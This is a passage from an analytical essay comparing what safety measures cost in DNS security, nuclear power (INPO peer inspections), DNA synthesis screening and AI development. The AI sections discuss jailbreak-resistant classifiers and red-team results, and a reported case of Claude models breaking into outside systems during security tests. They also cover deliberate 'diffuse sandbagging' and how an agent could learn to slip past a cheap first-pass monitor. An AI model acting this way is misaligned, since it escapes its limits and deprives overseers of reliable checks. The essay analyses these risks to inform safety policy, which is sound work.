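DNSSEC is the clearest evidence here against the small-overhead threshold, because it shows that when a measure costs little, a small return can decide whether firms adopt it. Signing cost little in every country, but it became common where sellers received a small discount and remained rare for .com names. The biggest websites likewise ignored an affordable measure until their visitors were about to see a warning.

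Nobody has measured the full cost of blocking forged addresses as a share of revenue, and a network engineer who fears an outage may be right to count that risk as a cost. A defender of the threshold could therefore argue that these measures cost more than they appeared to. But almost any refusal could then be due to a hidden cost, which makes the threshold harder to test. Hidden costs also don't explain why so many networks accept the same risk for no reward.

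Those networks show that some operators will adopt a measure even when they pay for it and get nothing back. But partial adoption leaves much of the forged-address problem in place, because attackers need only find a network that doesn't filter. Luckie and colleagues think the remaining networks will probably act only if equipment makers turn filtering on by default. Operators would then have to make an effort to turn it off, and those who say they lack the time to filter would probably leave it on.

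## Industries where one firm's failure harms all: nuclear power and DNA synthesis

After a nuclear accident, people blame the rest of the industry, whereas nobody blames a network's competitors when it lets forged packets out. Electricity can come from other sources, so a government can close every reactor in the country, as Germany eventually did after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Companies that make DNA to order could also all suffer if someone used one supplier's product to start a pandemic.

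Firms that share a risk still have an incentive to free-ride. In an invented example, an accident would cost the owners of nuclear plants $50 billion in total, and one company owns 7% of the industry. A safety measure at its plant would cost $1 million a year and lower the yearly chance of an accident by one in 10,000. The measure is worth $5 million a year to the industry but only $350,000 to the company, which would refuse to pay for it. The other owners would gain the remaining $4.65 million, so they have good reason to inspect the plant and put pressure on its owner, a practice called peer enforcement.

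### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

In March 1979 an accident damaged the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That December the utilities that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which a presidential panel had recommended (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, Claims Journal, 2010). *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes one chief executive telling the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees calls the system that followed "communitarian regulation" in *Hostages of Each Other*.

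All 22 companies licensed to operate or build commercial nuclear plants in the United States belong to INPO, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025). Inspectors visit each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review by 18 to 25 experts and a visit by a smaller team. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and assess the managers. They score the plant from 1 to 5 and present the results to the utility's chief executive. Between visits, INPO's staff monitor each plant's monthly data. Many of the inspectors work for other utilities, which expected to lend about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

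INPO's standards go beyond federal rules. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, said INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The two organisations' ratings support this. An INPO executive said that just under 70% of stations were in the category that needs the least attention (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*), while the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025 (Nuclear Engineering International, *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*). INPO's figure seems to include some foreign stations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a plant can satisfy the NRC and still fall short of INPO's standards.

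### What happens to a utility that falls short

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted that INPO had no legal authority over utilities, so INPO has had to apply pressure in other ways. At an annual meeting, its president showed the utilities' chief executives how each utility had scored, by name, starting with the best. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". At first INPO also sent its reports on each plant to the whole industry, but the wording became so tactful that the reports lost much of their force. It now sends a plant's report to the owner and keeps it from competitors and the public. Taylor and Wolak quote INPO's then chief executive as saying that confidentiality led to franker discussions.

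The best-known test of INPO's power was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Inspectors repeatedly found that the managers didn't enforce standards and that the owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't support the necessary changes. INPO's president wrote a stern letter and met the company's chief executive, but a further inspection still found many problems. INPO then formed a panel from the industry, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes. The NRC had also put pressure on the company by ordering the plant to shut down in 1987 after operators were found asleep on duty.

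Poor ratings also cost money. Utilities have authorised INPO to share its evaluations with their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the results affect their premiums. Devanney, an energy blogger, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, leaving would cost an owner far more than membership does, though a blog is weak evidence of how insurers would behave.

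Federal regulation adds to the pressure. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the owner hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. The NRC also accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes as meeting a legal requirement. INPO can suspend a member that ignores it, and that member could expect closer attention from the insurer and the NRC.

Some utilities challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The industry responded by giving INPO more authority. By contrast, the chemical industry did not use its power to expel members from Responsible Care.

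### What INPO costs

INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues. Its 2024 tax filing, as reproduced in Siviq's *Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, shows expenses of $113 million. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, puts the average cost of generating nuclear electricity in 2023 at $31.76 per megawatt-hour in *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025). The report's figures imply an output of about 770 million megawatt-hours and a total cost of $24.5 billion. INPO's budget is therefore about 0.45% of generating cost, or 14 cents per megawatt-hour.

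That comes to about $2 million a year for each of the country's 54 plant sites. The American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* estimates that government regulation costs the average plant $60 million a year, thirty times as much. The think tank regards much of this regulation as a burden, but even if the true figure were half as large, INPO's dues would be only about a fifteenth of it.

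The dues don't include the salaries of employees whom utilities lend to INPO, or the cost of correcting the problems that inspectors find. The cost of corrections could be much larger, but no total has been published. If corrections added a hypothetical 5% to a plant's operating costs, they would cost 97 cents per megawatt-hour, or 3% of the total cost of generation. The full premium may therefore be several times the 0.45%.

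Firms may recover some or all of this money. Jeff Place, the INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Preventing 11 shutdowns a year across the industry would therefore cover INPO's budget. Keeping reactors running is also valuable because most of their costs are fixed. Taylor and Wolak put wholesale electricity prices at $50–60 per megawatt-hour and a plant's variable costs at about $15. At the low end of that price range, the margin is $35 per megawatt-hour, and INPO would cover its budget if it kept each reactor running for an extra 33 hours a year.

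### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s, about 91% in 2010 and 93% more recently. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after the Three Mile Island accident, and fell most at the plants that had been least reliable. The country has had no major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island.

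Output and outages are imperfect measures of safety, because an owner can keep a plant running when it should shut down. Every utility joined INPO, so there was no control group, and several other things changed at the same time. The NRC reformed its own oversight. More experienced companies took over plants, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by the time Taylor and Wolak wrote. State regulators began rewarding owners for higher output, and new wholesale markets gave many owners another reason to keep their plants running. Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major factor but do not estimate how much of the improvement it caused.

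Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry's oversight, points to plants that INPO failed to correct. One was Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a near miss and was out of service for more than a year. Because INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's, a plant that falls below the legal minimum must already have fallen below INPO's. If peer enforcement always worked, the regulator would never find a plant in serious violation. Lochbaum's examples show that it sometimes fails, but outsiders can't count its successes because INPO's reports are confidential.

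Utilities may also have accepted INPO because their customers paid for it. Under traditional price regulation, a utility can recover its reasonable costs through electricity rates, so safety spending needn't reduce its profit. It also gains little by running a plant beyond safe limits when electricity is scarce, because it can't charge more. By 2023, however, 23 of the 54 sites sold power at market prices, and their owners had no guarantee of recovering their costs.

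| Cost per megawatt-hour, 2023 | Price-regulated plants | Plants selling at market prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | $5.62 | $4.92 |
| Capital spending | $9.63 | $3.72 |
| Operations, including maintenance and training | $19.31 | $19.48 |
| Total | $34.56 | $28.11 |

Plant owners with and without guaranteed cost recovery stayed in INPO and spent almost the same on operations. The guarantee is therefore not necessary to keep firms paying, though it probably made INPO easier to establish. Owners without it spent much less on capital. They may have postponed improvements, or regulated utilities may have invested more than necessary because they could charge customers for it. The comparison leaves out plants that had already closed, often because low electricity prices no longer covered their costs.

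Market prices also tempt owners to delay safety shutdowns. Taylor and Wolak note that wholesale prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn almost $3 million in an hour, more than an average site's annual INPO dues. An owner who delayed a shutdown to collect that money would put every other owner at risk, so the case for peer enforcement became stronger as guaranteed cost recovery became less common.

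### Reactor startups that haven't joined

Dozens of new companies now want to build reactors, and some doubt that joining INPO is worth the trouble. Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new designs, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's supplier programme in April 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Several others left the possibility open, and Oklo said it hoped to join the supplier programme. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

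The other startups can't yet be called free-riders, since most have no reactor to inspect. But an accident at a startup's plant could close reactors owned by INPO's members, and the startup has less to lose than an owner of twenty reactors. Startups also haven't yet seen INPO's help make a plant more reliable, so they may view that help as more bureaucracy. They could change their minds once they have fuel on site and need insurance.

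The NRC has proposed cutting its routine inspection procedures from 47 to 30, and since July 2025 its inspectors have checked only the minimum number of items. Nieh has justified fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. This may be reasonable for the existing plants, but INPO has never operated without a strong regulator backing it. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling in 2010, the commission's co-chairman said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

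### How DNA suppliers check orders

Researchers who need a particular stretch of DNA can send its sequence to a company that makes it for them. Suppliers that take precautions compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and verify the customer's identity. If an order raises concern, a specialist asks the customer what it is for, and the company may refuse it or tell the authorities.

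The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a trade association, introduced its screening recommendations in 2009, a year before the US government issued its own, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). Members commit to a common protocol for screening both orders and customers. They represented about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity in 2017, according to *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

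Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an estimate that suppliers still leave 20% of orders unscreened. These orders may not all come from the 20% of capacity outside the IGSC, because some non-members screen their orders and nobody routinely checks whether members do. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, in *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), complained of "little enforceability and visibility", even for companies in the IGSC. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium held workshops with suppliers in 2024 and found that they had no way to measure how well their screening worked, so a company could fail to meet the standard without knowing it.

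### When the product gets cheaper but the checks don't

Software does most of the screening cheaply, but reviewing a flagged order takes skilled staff. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supplier flags one order in 100 and pays a specialist $100 to review it. The reviews add an average of $1 per order, which is 1% of the price if an order costs $100. If better manufacturing lowers the price to $20, the same reviews add 5%. A company with a strict limit of 3% of the price would then drop the reviews, even though their cost had not changed.

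NTI warned that the growing burden of screening created "strong disincentives" to continue it in full. Yet Hovde and colleagues report that many major suppliers still screen voluntarily. They describe screening as a relatively small part of operating costs for makers of long or complex sequences, because that DNA is so hard to make. Screening could take up a larger share of costs for bulk suppliers, which sell a cheaper product, but they can spread the cost of software over many more orders.

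Free screening tools, such as SecureDNA, SeqScreen Nano and the Common Mechanism from the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, have also lowered the cost. Hovde and colleagues say low-cost tools have helped screening spread, but they don't compare how many companies screened before and after the tools appeared. Companies that use free software still have to pay for human review. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that the biggest cost was uncertainty about what counted as "good enough" screening. A supplier that doesn't know what its competitors do may spend too much, or worry that it is the only one spending anything.

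### Why some suppliers want a law

Many DNA suppliers have adopted a voluntary standard and would also like a law, unlike the firms in earlier examples, which adopted standards to avoid one. This makes commercial sense because, if a company spends 2% of its revenue on screening and a competitor spends nothing, a law requiring both to screen would cost the first company nothing extra and remove the competitor's advantage. A clear law would also define what counts as adequate screening.

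Asking for such a law is therefore not evidence that a company would accept a higher premium than it already pays. The interviews also don't show how common this view is, because Hovde and colleagues base their account of industry support on companies and scientists who had already spoken in favour of legislation. Two of the three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates mandatory screening.

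Opponents worry that large suppliers would use a screening law to burden new competitors. Hovde and colleagues reply that screening is cheap and that economies of scale in manufacturing are a much bigger obstacle to newcomers. But if screening is cheap, it is harder to explain why so many orders go unscreened. The best explanation may be the same as for DNSSEC, where even a low cost deterred website owners because they got almost nothing in return. Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis that found £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, but nearly all of those benefits go to the public. A disaster, or even a near miss, would hurt all suppliers by damaging the industry's reputation, but an individual company may consider that risk remote.

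The United States had no universal screening requirement in January 2026, but since 2024 federal policy has required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 continued this approach. The rule gives suppliers a commercial reason to adopt the standard, but the 2024 version relied on them to declare their own compliance, as defence contractors did.

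The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology warned that a law that applied only to American suppliers could drive customers abroad. A condition on buyers partly avoids this problem, because it covers foreign suppliers that want American customers. When Hovde and colleagues wrote, only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the federal screening framework, though others belonged to the IGSC and said they screened.

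### Why shared risk led to inspections in only one industry

| | Nuclear power | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 22 INPO members, including every US operator | About four large bulk suppliers and dozens of smaller ones |
| Known cost | Dues of 0.45% of generating cost, plus repairs | No published cost per order in the works cited here |
| Recovering the cost | Through regulated rates at 31 of 54 sites | Only through prices, in a competitive market |
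| Checks on members | Visits about every two years and monthly data | Mostly companies' own declarations |
| Penalties | Higher insurance costs, pressure on managers, suspension, federal enforcement | Loss of federally funded customers |

Cost recovery probably explains less of the difference than the table suggests, since nuclear plants that sell at market prices stayed in INPO too. How easily outsiders can see poor safety practices seems more important. An experienced operator who spends days inside a plant can see whether its owner has neglected it. DNA from a supplier that screens its orders looks like DNA from one that doesn't, so customers and competitors can't tell which suppliers screen without examining their records or testing their systems.

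The four large DNA suppliers are few enough to agree to inspect each other. But someone with bad intentions would need only one supplier that didn't screen orders, and the large companies can't force a small competitor in another country to do so. American utilities, by contrast, could bring every domestic plant into INPO because each utility needed a licence and insurance and couldn't move its reactors abroad.

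A disaster may also threaten the DNA synthesis industry less than it would nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak suggest that banks have less reason than nuclear utilities to police each other because governments consider banking essential and won't shut it down. Synthetic DNA is similarly essential to medical research, so a disaster would probably bring strict regulation rather than a shutdown. Companies that already want regulation would have little to fear from that except damage to their reputation.

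Nuclear utilities ran commercial reactors for about two decades without creating anything like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They acted only after the accident at Three Mile Island made their shared risk obvious. DNA suppliers wrote their standard without waiting for a disaster, but they haven't yet given anyone the power to enforce it.

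## What AI safety measures cost their developers

DNA suppliers screen orders for sequences that could help someone make a weapon, and some AI developers screen conversations for the same reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the cost of its screening in 2025 and again in 2026, after redesigning the system to make it cheaper. The figures for most other AI safety measures are rougher.

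### Screening for weapons-related content

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but some people find wordings that get an answer anyway. The company therefore built classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block exchanges that seem dangerous. To train them, it had Claude write large numbers of artificial examples based on rules that permit, for instance, recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

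In a two-month contest to defeat the first prototype, none of the 183 participants found a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used so much computing power that Anthropic thought it might not be practical.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, an increase that was not statistically significant. The classifiers reduced the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

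An overhead of 23.7% is more than twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. Anthropic's own researchers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that computing costs and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the 2025 system. (Leike, who had joined Anthropic by then, is one of the paper's 29 authors.) The team built three new designs and compared them with one like the 2025 system. They counted a serious failure whenever a tester found a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

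| Design | Computing, relative to the 2025-style system | Serious failures per million test requests | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-style classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A check inside the model, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

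The 40-fold reduction in computing that Cunningham and colleagues report for the final design is relative to their most expensive design, a single classifier that uses 150% as much computing as the 2025-style system. Relative to the 2025-style system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final design's overhead compared with an unguarded model at roughly 1%. This is consistent with the other figures, since the final design uses 3.5% as much computing as the 2025-style system, which had an overhead of 23.7%, and 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

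The 1% figure is calculated for a system guarding Claude Opus 4.0, but the researchers ran their month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic charged more for Opus than for Sonnet, presumably because Opus took more computing to run. A classifier of a given size adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a more expensive model, so the overhead on a cheaper one could be well above 1%.

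These overheads are all smaller as a share of revenue than as a share of the cost of running models. If a developer hypothetically spent 40% of its revenue on running its models, an overhead of 23.7% would cost 9.5% of revenue, and an overhead of 1% would cost 0.4%. The developer could recover some of that cost from customers who pay by use.

### Where the savings came from

Most of the savings came from no longer running an expensive classifier on every conversation. In the two-classifier design, a cheap model checks everything and passes about 10% of conversations to a better one. The cost is

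overhead = cost of the first check + share passed on × cost of the second check

The first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second, which checks only the 10% of traffic that the first flags. Using both therefore costs about 43% (33% + 10%) of what it would cost to run the second on everything. The first classifier can also be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads only to a second check, whereas in a system with one classifier it would turn away a customer.

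The researchers also built the second classifier from a newer, more efficient model, which by itself cut the cost to a third. Anthropic would have developed efficient small models anyway to sell them, so its safety work benefited from progress made for other reasons, much as Google's bounds checks benefited from compiler improvements made for newer languages.

The final design replaces the first classifier with a probe, which reuses computation that the guarded model has already done. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers that represent the text so far, and it normally discards them. The probe multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results to score how likely the conversation is to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation required using Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs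 about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

In the trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combined their scores. If running that classifier on all traffic would add 20% to computing (again an invented figure), running it on 5.5% would add 1.1%.

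The cheapest design also had the lowest failure rate, though the evidence for its failure rate is weaker than the evidence for its savings. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious failure. At the 2025-style system's failure rate, they would have been expected to find about four, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the paid testing programme had broken the two-classifier design completely, using automated tools and substantial effort.

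The 1% figure excludes the cost of developing the cheaper safeguard. If each of the paper's 29 authors spent half a year on the project and cost Anthropic $1 million a year (both guesses), the project cost $14.5 million. A company that spends more than $64 million a year on running its models would recover that amount within a year by reducing the overhead from 23.7% to 1%. A large developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to make a safeguard cheaper once it has decided to use one. Smaller developers can copy the published method for free.

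Someone also has to maintain the safeguard. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

Outsiders can seldom work out these costs. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compares several cheaper ways to screen requests.

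| Method | Extra computing | Detection on stored test data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, a quarter of the model's size | About 25% | Good |
| Retraining a copy of the model's last layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | Slightly better than the separate classifier |
| Probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | About as good as a classifier 2% of the model's size |

Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential, so the researchers used illustrative costs for the last layer and the probe. They also had not yet tested these methods against people trying to defeat them, and a method that does well on old attacks can still fail on new ones.

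### Refused requests and lost customers

In the researchers' own comparison, the 2025-style system refused 0.073% of real requests and the final system refused 0.05%, a drop of about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. Anthropic describes the final rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, which probably overstates the improvement.

Scientists can also face a much higher refusal rate than the average of one in 2,000 requests. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of requests concerned biology and accounted for all the refusals, 5% of biology requests would be refused. A biotechnology company might then choose another model, even though most customers would never notice the safeguard.

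Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to regard the cost as large. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to a critic, in which he lists the company's biological safeguards among steps that were "very costly to us commercially". That description hardly fits a 1% increase in computing. Amodei may have been thinking of lost customers, or he may have exaggerated, since he was defending his company's record. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, accepts that the steps were expensive but thinks that other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

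### Effects of safety training on capability

A classifier leaves the model it guards unchanged, whereas safety training can change how well a model does other tasks. It made InstructGPT better at some and worse at others. Anthropic's researchers cite possible side effects on performance as one reason not to train Claude itself to detect dangerous requests.

To measure how safety training affects a model's capability, a developer has to compare versions of the model trained with and without it. Benchmark results for the finished model are not enough, because they also reflect everything else the developer did to improve it. Few people outside the company have access to both versions.

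Even a measured drop in performance is hard to price. Suppose safety training reduces a model's success rate on programming tasks from 80% to 76%, and users repeat each failed task until it succeeds. The original model needs an average of 1.25 attempts per task and the safer one needs 1.32, or about 5% more computing. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the safer model can never do some of the tasks, extra computing won't make up for the drop.

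### Monitoring AI agents

Developers increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using other software. To supervise them, a developer has to check what they do as well as what they write. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated reviews of what agents have done, checks on changes to code, limits on what an agent can reach, and classifiers that can block an action.

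Reviewing an agent's work afterwards uses computing power but does not slow the agent down. A check that can block an action may make the agent wait, and even short waits add up over many steps. For example, if an agent takes 200 steps to finish a one-hour task and each step needs a one-second check, the checks add over three minutes, or about 6%.

An investigation by Anthropic in 2026 gives an idea of how much work is involved. The company had discovered that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told the tests were simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. That search missed some records, which included a fourth incident.

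The company then searched much more widely, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It first scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious as the four already known.

At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per record, having Claude review all 481 million records would have cost $48 million, compared with $920,000 for the 9.2 million. The simple first scan would add little to the total. The method worked because the investigators knew what to look for, and web addresses are easy to find.

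### Testing and delay

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before Anthropic released it. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was not paid, so it bore the cost of its evaluators' time, which was a subsidy to Anthropic in the terms used for other industries.

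It is unclear whether such testing delays a release. METR (2026) dates its observations of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to September 23 and published them on November 9. METR had tested an early version, and Anthropic could have kept developing the model during those 47 days, so the gap does not measure delay.

Safety testing can cost a developer much more if it delays a release than if it runs alongside other work. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a week more in sales than the one it replaces. Two weeks of testing would cost $200 million in lost sales if the model were otherwise ready for release, and nothing if engineers needed those two weeks to finish it. Estimating the cost of testing from its length therefore requires knowing whether it delayed the release.

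Developers have also accepted delays. Amodei's list of costly steps includes postponing the release of Mythos. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Slowing it means the company gets a more capable model later, and the cost of that delay depends on what buyers and competitors do in the meantime.

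### Measurements, promises and guesses

The figures for safety research are the least reliable, because none of them measures what a company actually spent. OpenAI's 20% was a promise, the 5% in Gan's model was an assumption, and the 3% that Shlegeris imagined was a guess. Staff numbers would not show the cost either, because engineers who make a classifier cheaper are both doing safety research and cutting costs.

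| Cost | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for weapons classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | Developer's measurement |
| Computing for weapons classifiers, 2026 | About 1% | Developer's estimate for Opus 4.0 |
| Refusals caused by the 2025 classifiers | 0.38 percentage points | Measured, but not statistically significant |
| Refusals by the 2026 classifiers | 0.05% of requests | Measured on a month of real traffic |
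| Reviewing records of agents' work, 2026 | 481 million scanned, 9.2 million reviewed by Claude | Published volume, not a price |
| Outside testing, 2026 | Ten business days of access | Published duration, effect on release unknown |
| Computing for safety research | 3–20% | Guess, assumption and promise |

The best-documented costs are for a safeguard that later became cheap to run. This may be partly because firms prefer to publish low costs, though Anthropic published the 23.7% figure before it knew how far the overhead would fall.

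### When expensive checks on a few tasks are enough

The approach that made the classifiers cheap could also make much more expensive measures affordable. For example, if having several models and a human expert check the work makes a task ten times as expensive, doing so for 1% of tasks adds only 1% × 9 = 9% to the total cost.

However, the 1% has to be a share of computing rather than a share of tasks, and the riskiest tasks may also be the longest. Suppose a developer handles 100 tasks, of which 99 cost $1 each and the one chosen for treatment costs $10. Making that task ten times as expensive raises the total from $109 to $199, an overhead of 83%. A developer that assumed 1% of tasks meant 1% of computing would have expected an overhead of 9%.

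False alarms add to the cost. Suppose a developer runs a million tasks of equal size, 1,000 of them dangerous, and every task that the first check flags costs ten times as much to process. The developer can make the first check more or less sensitive.

| | Less sensitive | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| Harmless tasks flagged | 1% | 5% |
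| Tasks treated | 10,890 | 50,940 |
| Overhead | 9.8% | 46% |
| Dangerous tasks missed | 100 | 10 |

These figures are all invented, but harmless tasks greatly outnumber dangerous ones in any such system, so most of the money is spent on false alarms. With the less sensitive check, only one treated task in twelve is dangerous. Catching 90 more dangerous tasks raises the overhead from just under 10% to 46%, so a developer with a 10% limit would not catch them.

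This approach suits weapons-related requests because their subject is usually recognisable from the text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a quick first check for whether a conversation concerns biology, and runs a more expensive classifier only if it does. Developers can also single out certain agent actions in advance, such as gaining internet access or changing a security setting.

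Other dangers aren't confined to one task that a developer could target. Anthropic's *Risk Report* discusses "diffuse sandbagging", where a model deliberately does slightly worse than it could across many tasks. If a model did this while helping with safety research, each result might look like an ordinary mistake or an idea that didn't work. To find the pattern, a developer would have to check a large share of the work thoroughly, which would cost nearly as much as applying safeguards to everything.

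A cheap first check can also become the weakest part of the system, because if it wrongly passes a dangerous task as harmless, the better check never runs. This weakness matters more if the danger comes from the AI system itself. A capable agent working inside the company might learn which of its actions lead to a closer review, whereas someone who wants weapons instructions has to find a way past the check from outside.

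### Whether today's costs apply to more capable systems

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It had rated the risk very low in its previous report. If current safeguards were the reason for the low risk, their cost would be a reasonable guide to what safety costs.

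In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

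METR describes its review as relatively lightweight, and the review relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, if METR is right, the risk is low mainly for reasons other than Anthropic's current safety spending.

Suppose a current model that tried to cause a catastrophe would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, and a later model would succeed once in ten. To keep the risk the same, the developer would have to stop 99% of the attempts that current safeguards would let through. Models are improving quickly enough for this to matter. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another recent Claude model, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results can be checked. However, it thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to fully automate AI research.

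Better protection does not have to cost more. Between the 2025-style classifiers and the final design, the rate of serious failures fell by 73% and the computing required fell by more than 96%. But the engineers could measure both failures and computing. They could pay testers to attack each design, then grade the answers to see whether a cheaper version was worse.

Nobody can yet tell whether a safeguard against AI systems escaping human control would still work if it were made much cheaper. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests without becoming safer.

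Adequate safety measures might be cheap probes and occasional reviews, or they might require developers to train new models much more slowly. The cost of a six-month pause would depend on how much competitors gained in that time, and it couldn't be estimated from the 1% that Anthropic's classifiers add to computing.

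## Whether AI developers keep paying under competition

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, some of which have become expensive to keep. Their record is short and much of it is self-reported, but it offers some evidence of what developers do when a safeguard costs money and competitors may not match it.

### Evidence on the White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Their promises included testing powerful models for dangerous abilities, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House set no penalties and created no system for checking compliance.

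In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%.

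The scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero. Only one of the companies' commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish such evidence. Some high scores also mean little. OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research in the same year it dissolved its best-known safety team. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although half of the sixteen made no models that produce either.

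The differences between practices are more informative than the ranking of companies.

| Practice | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
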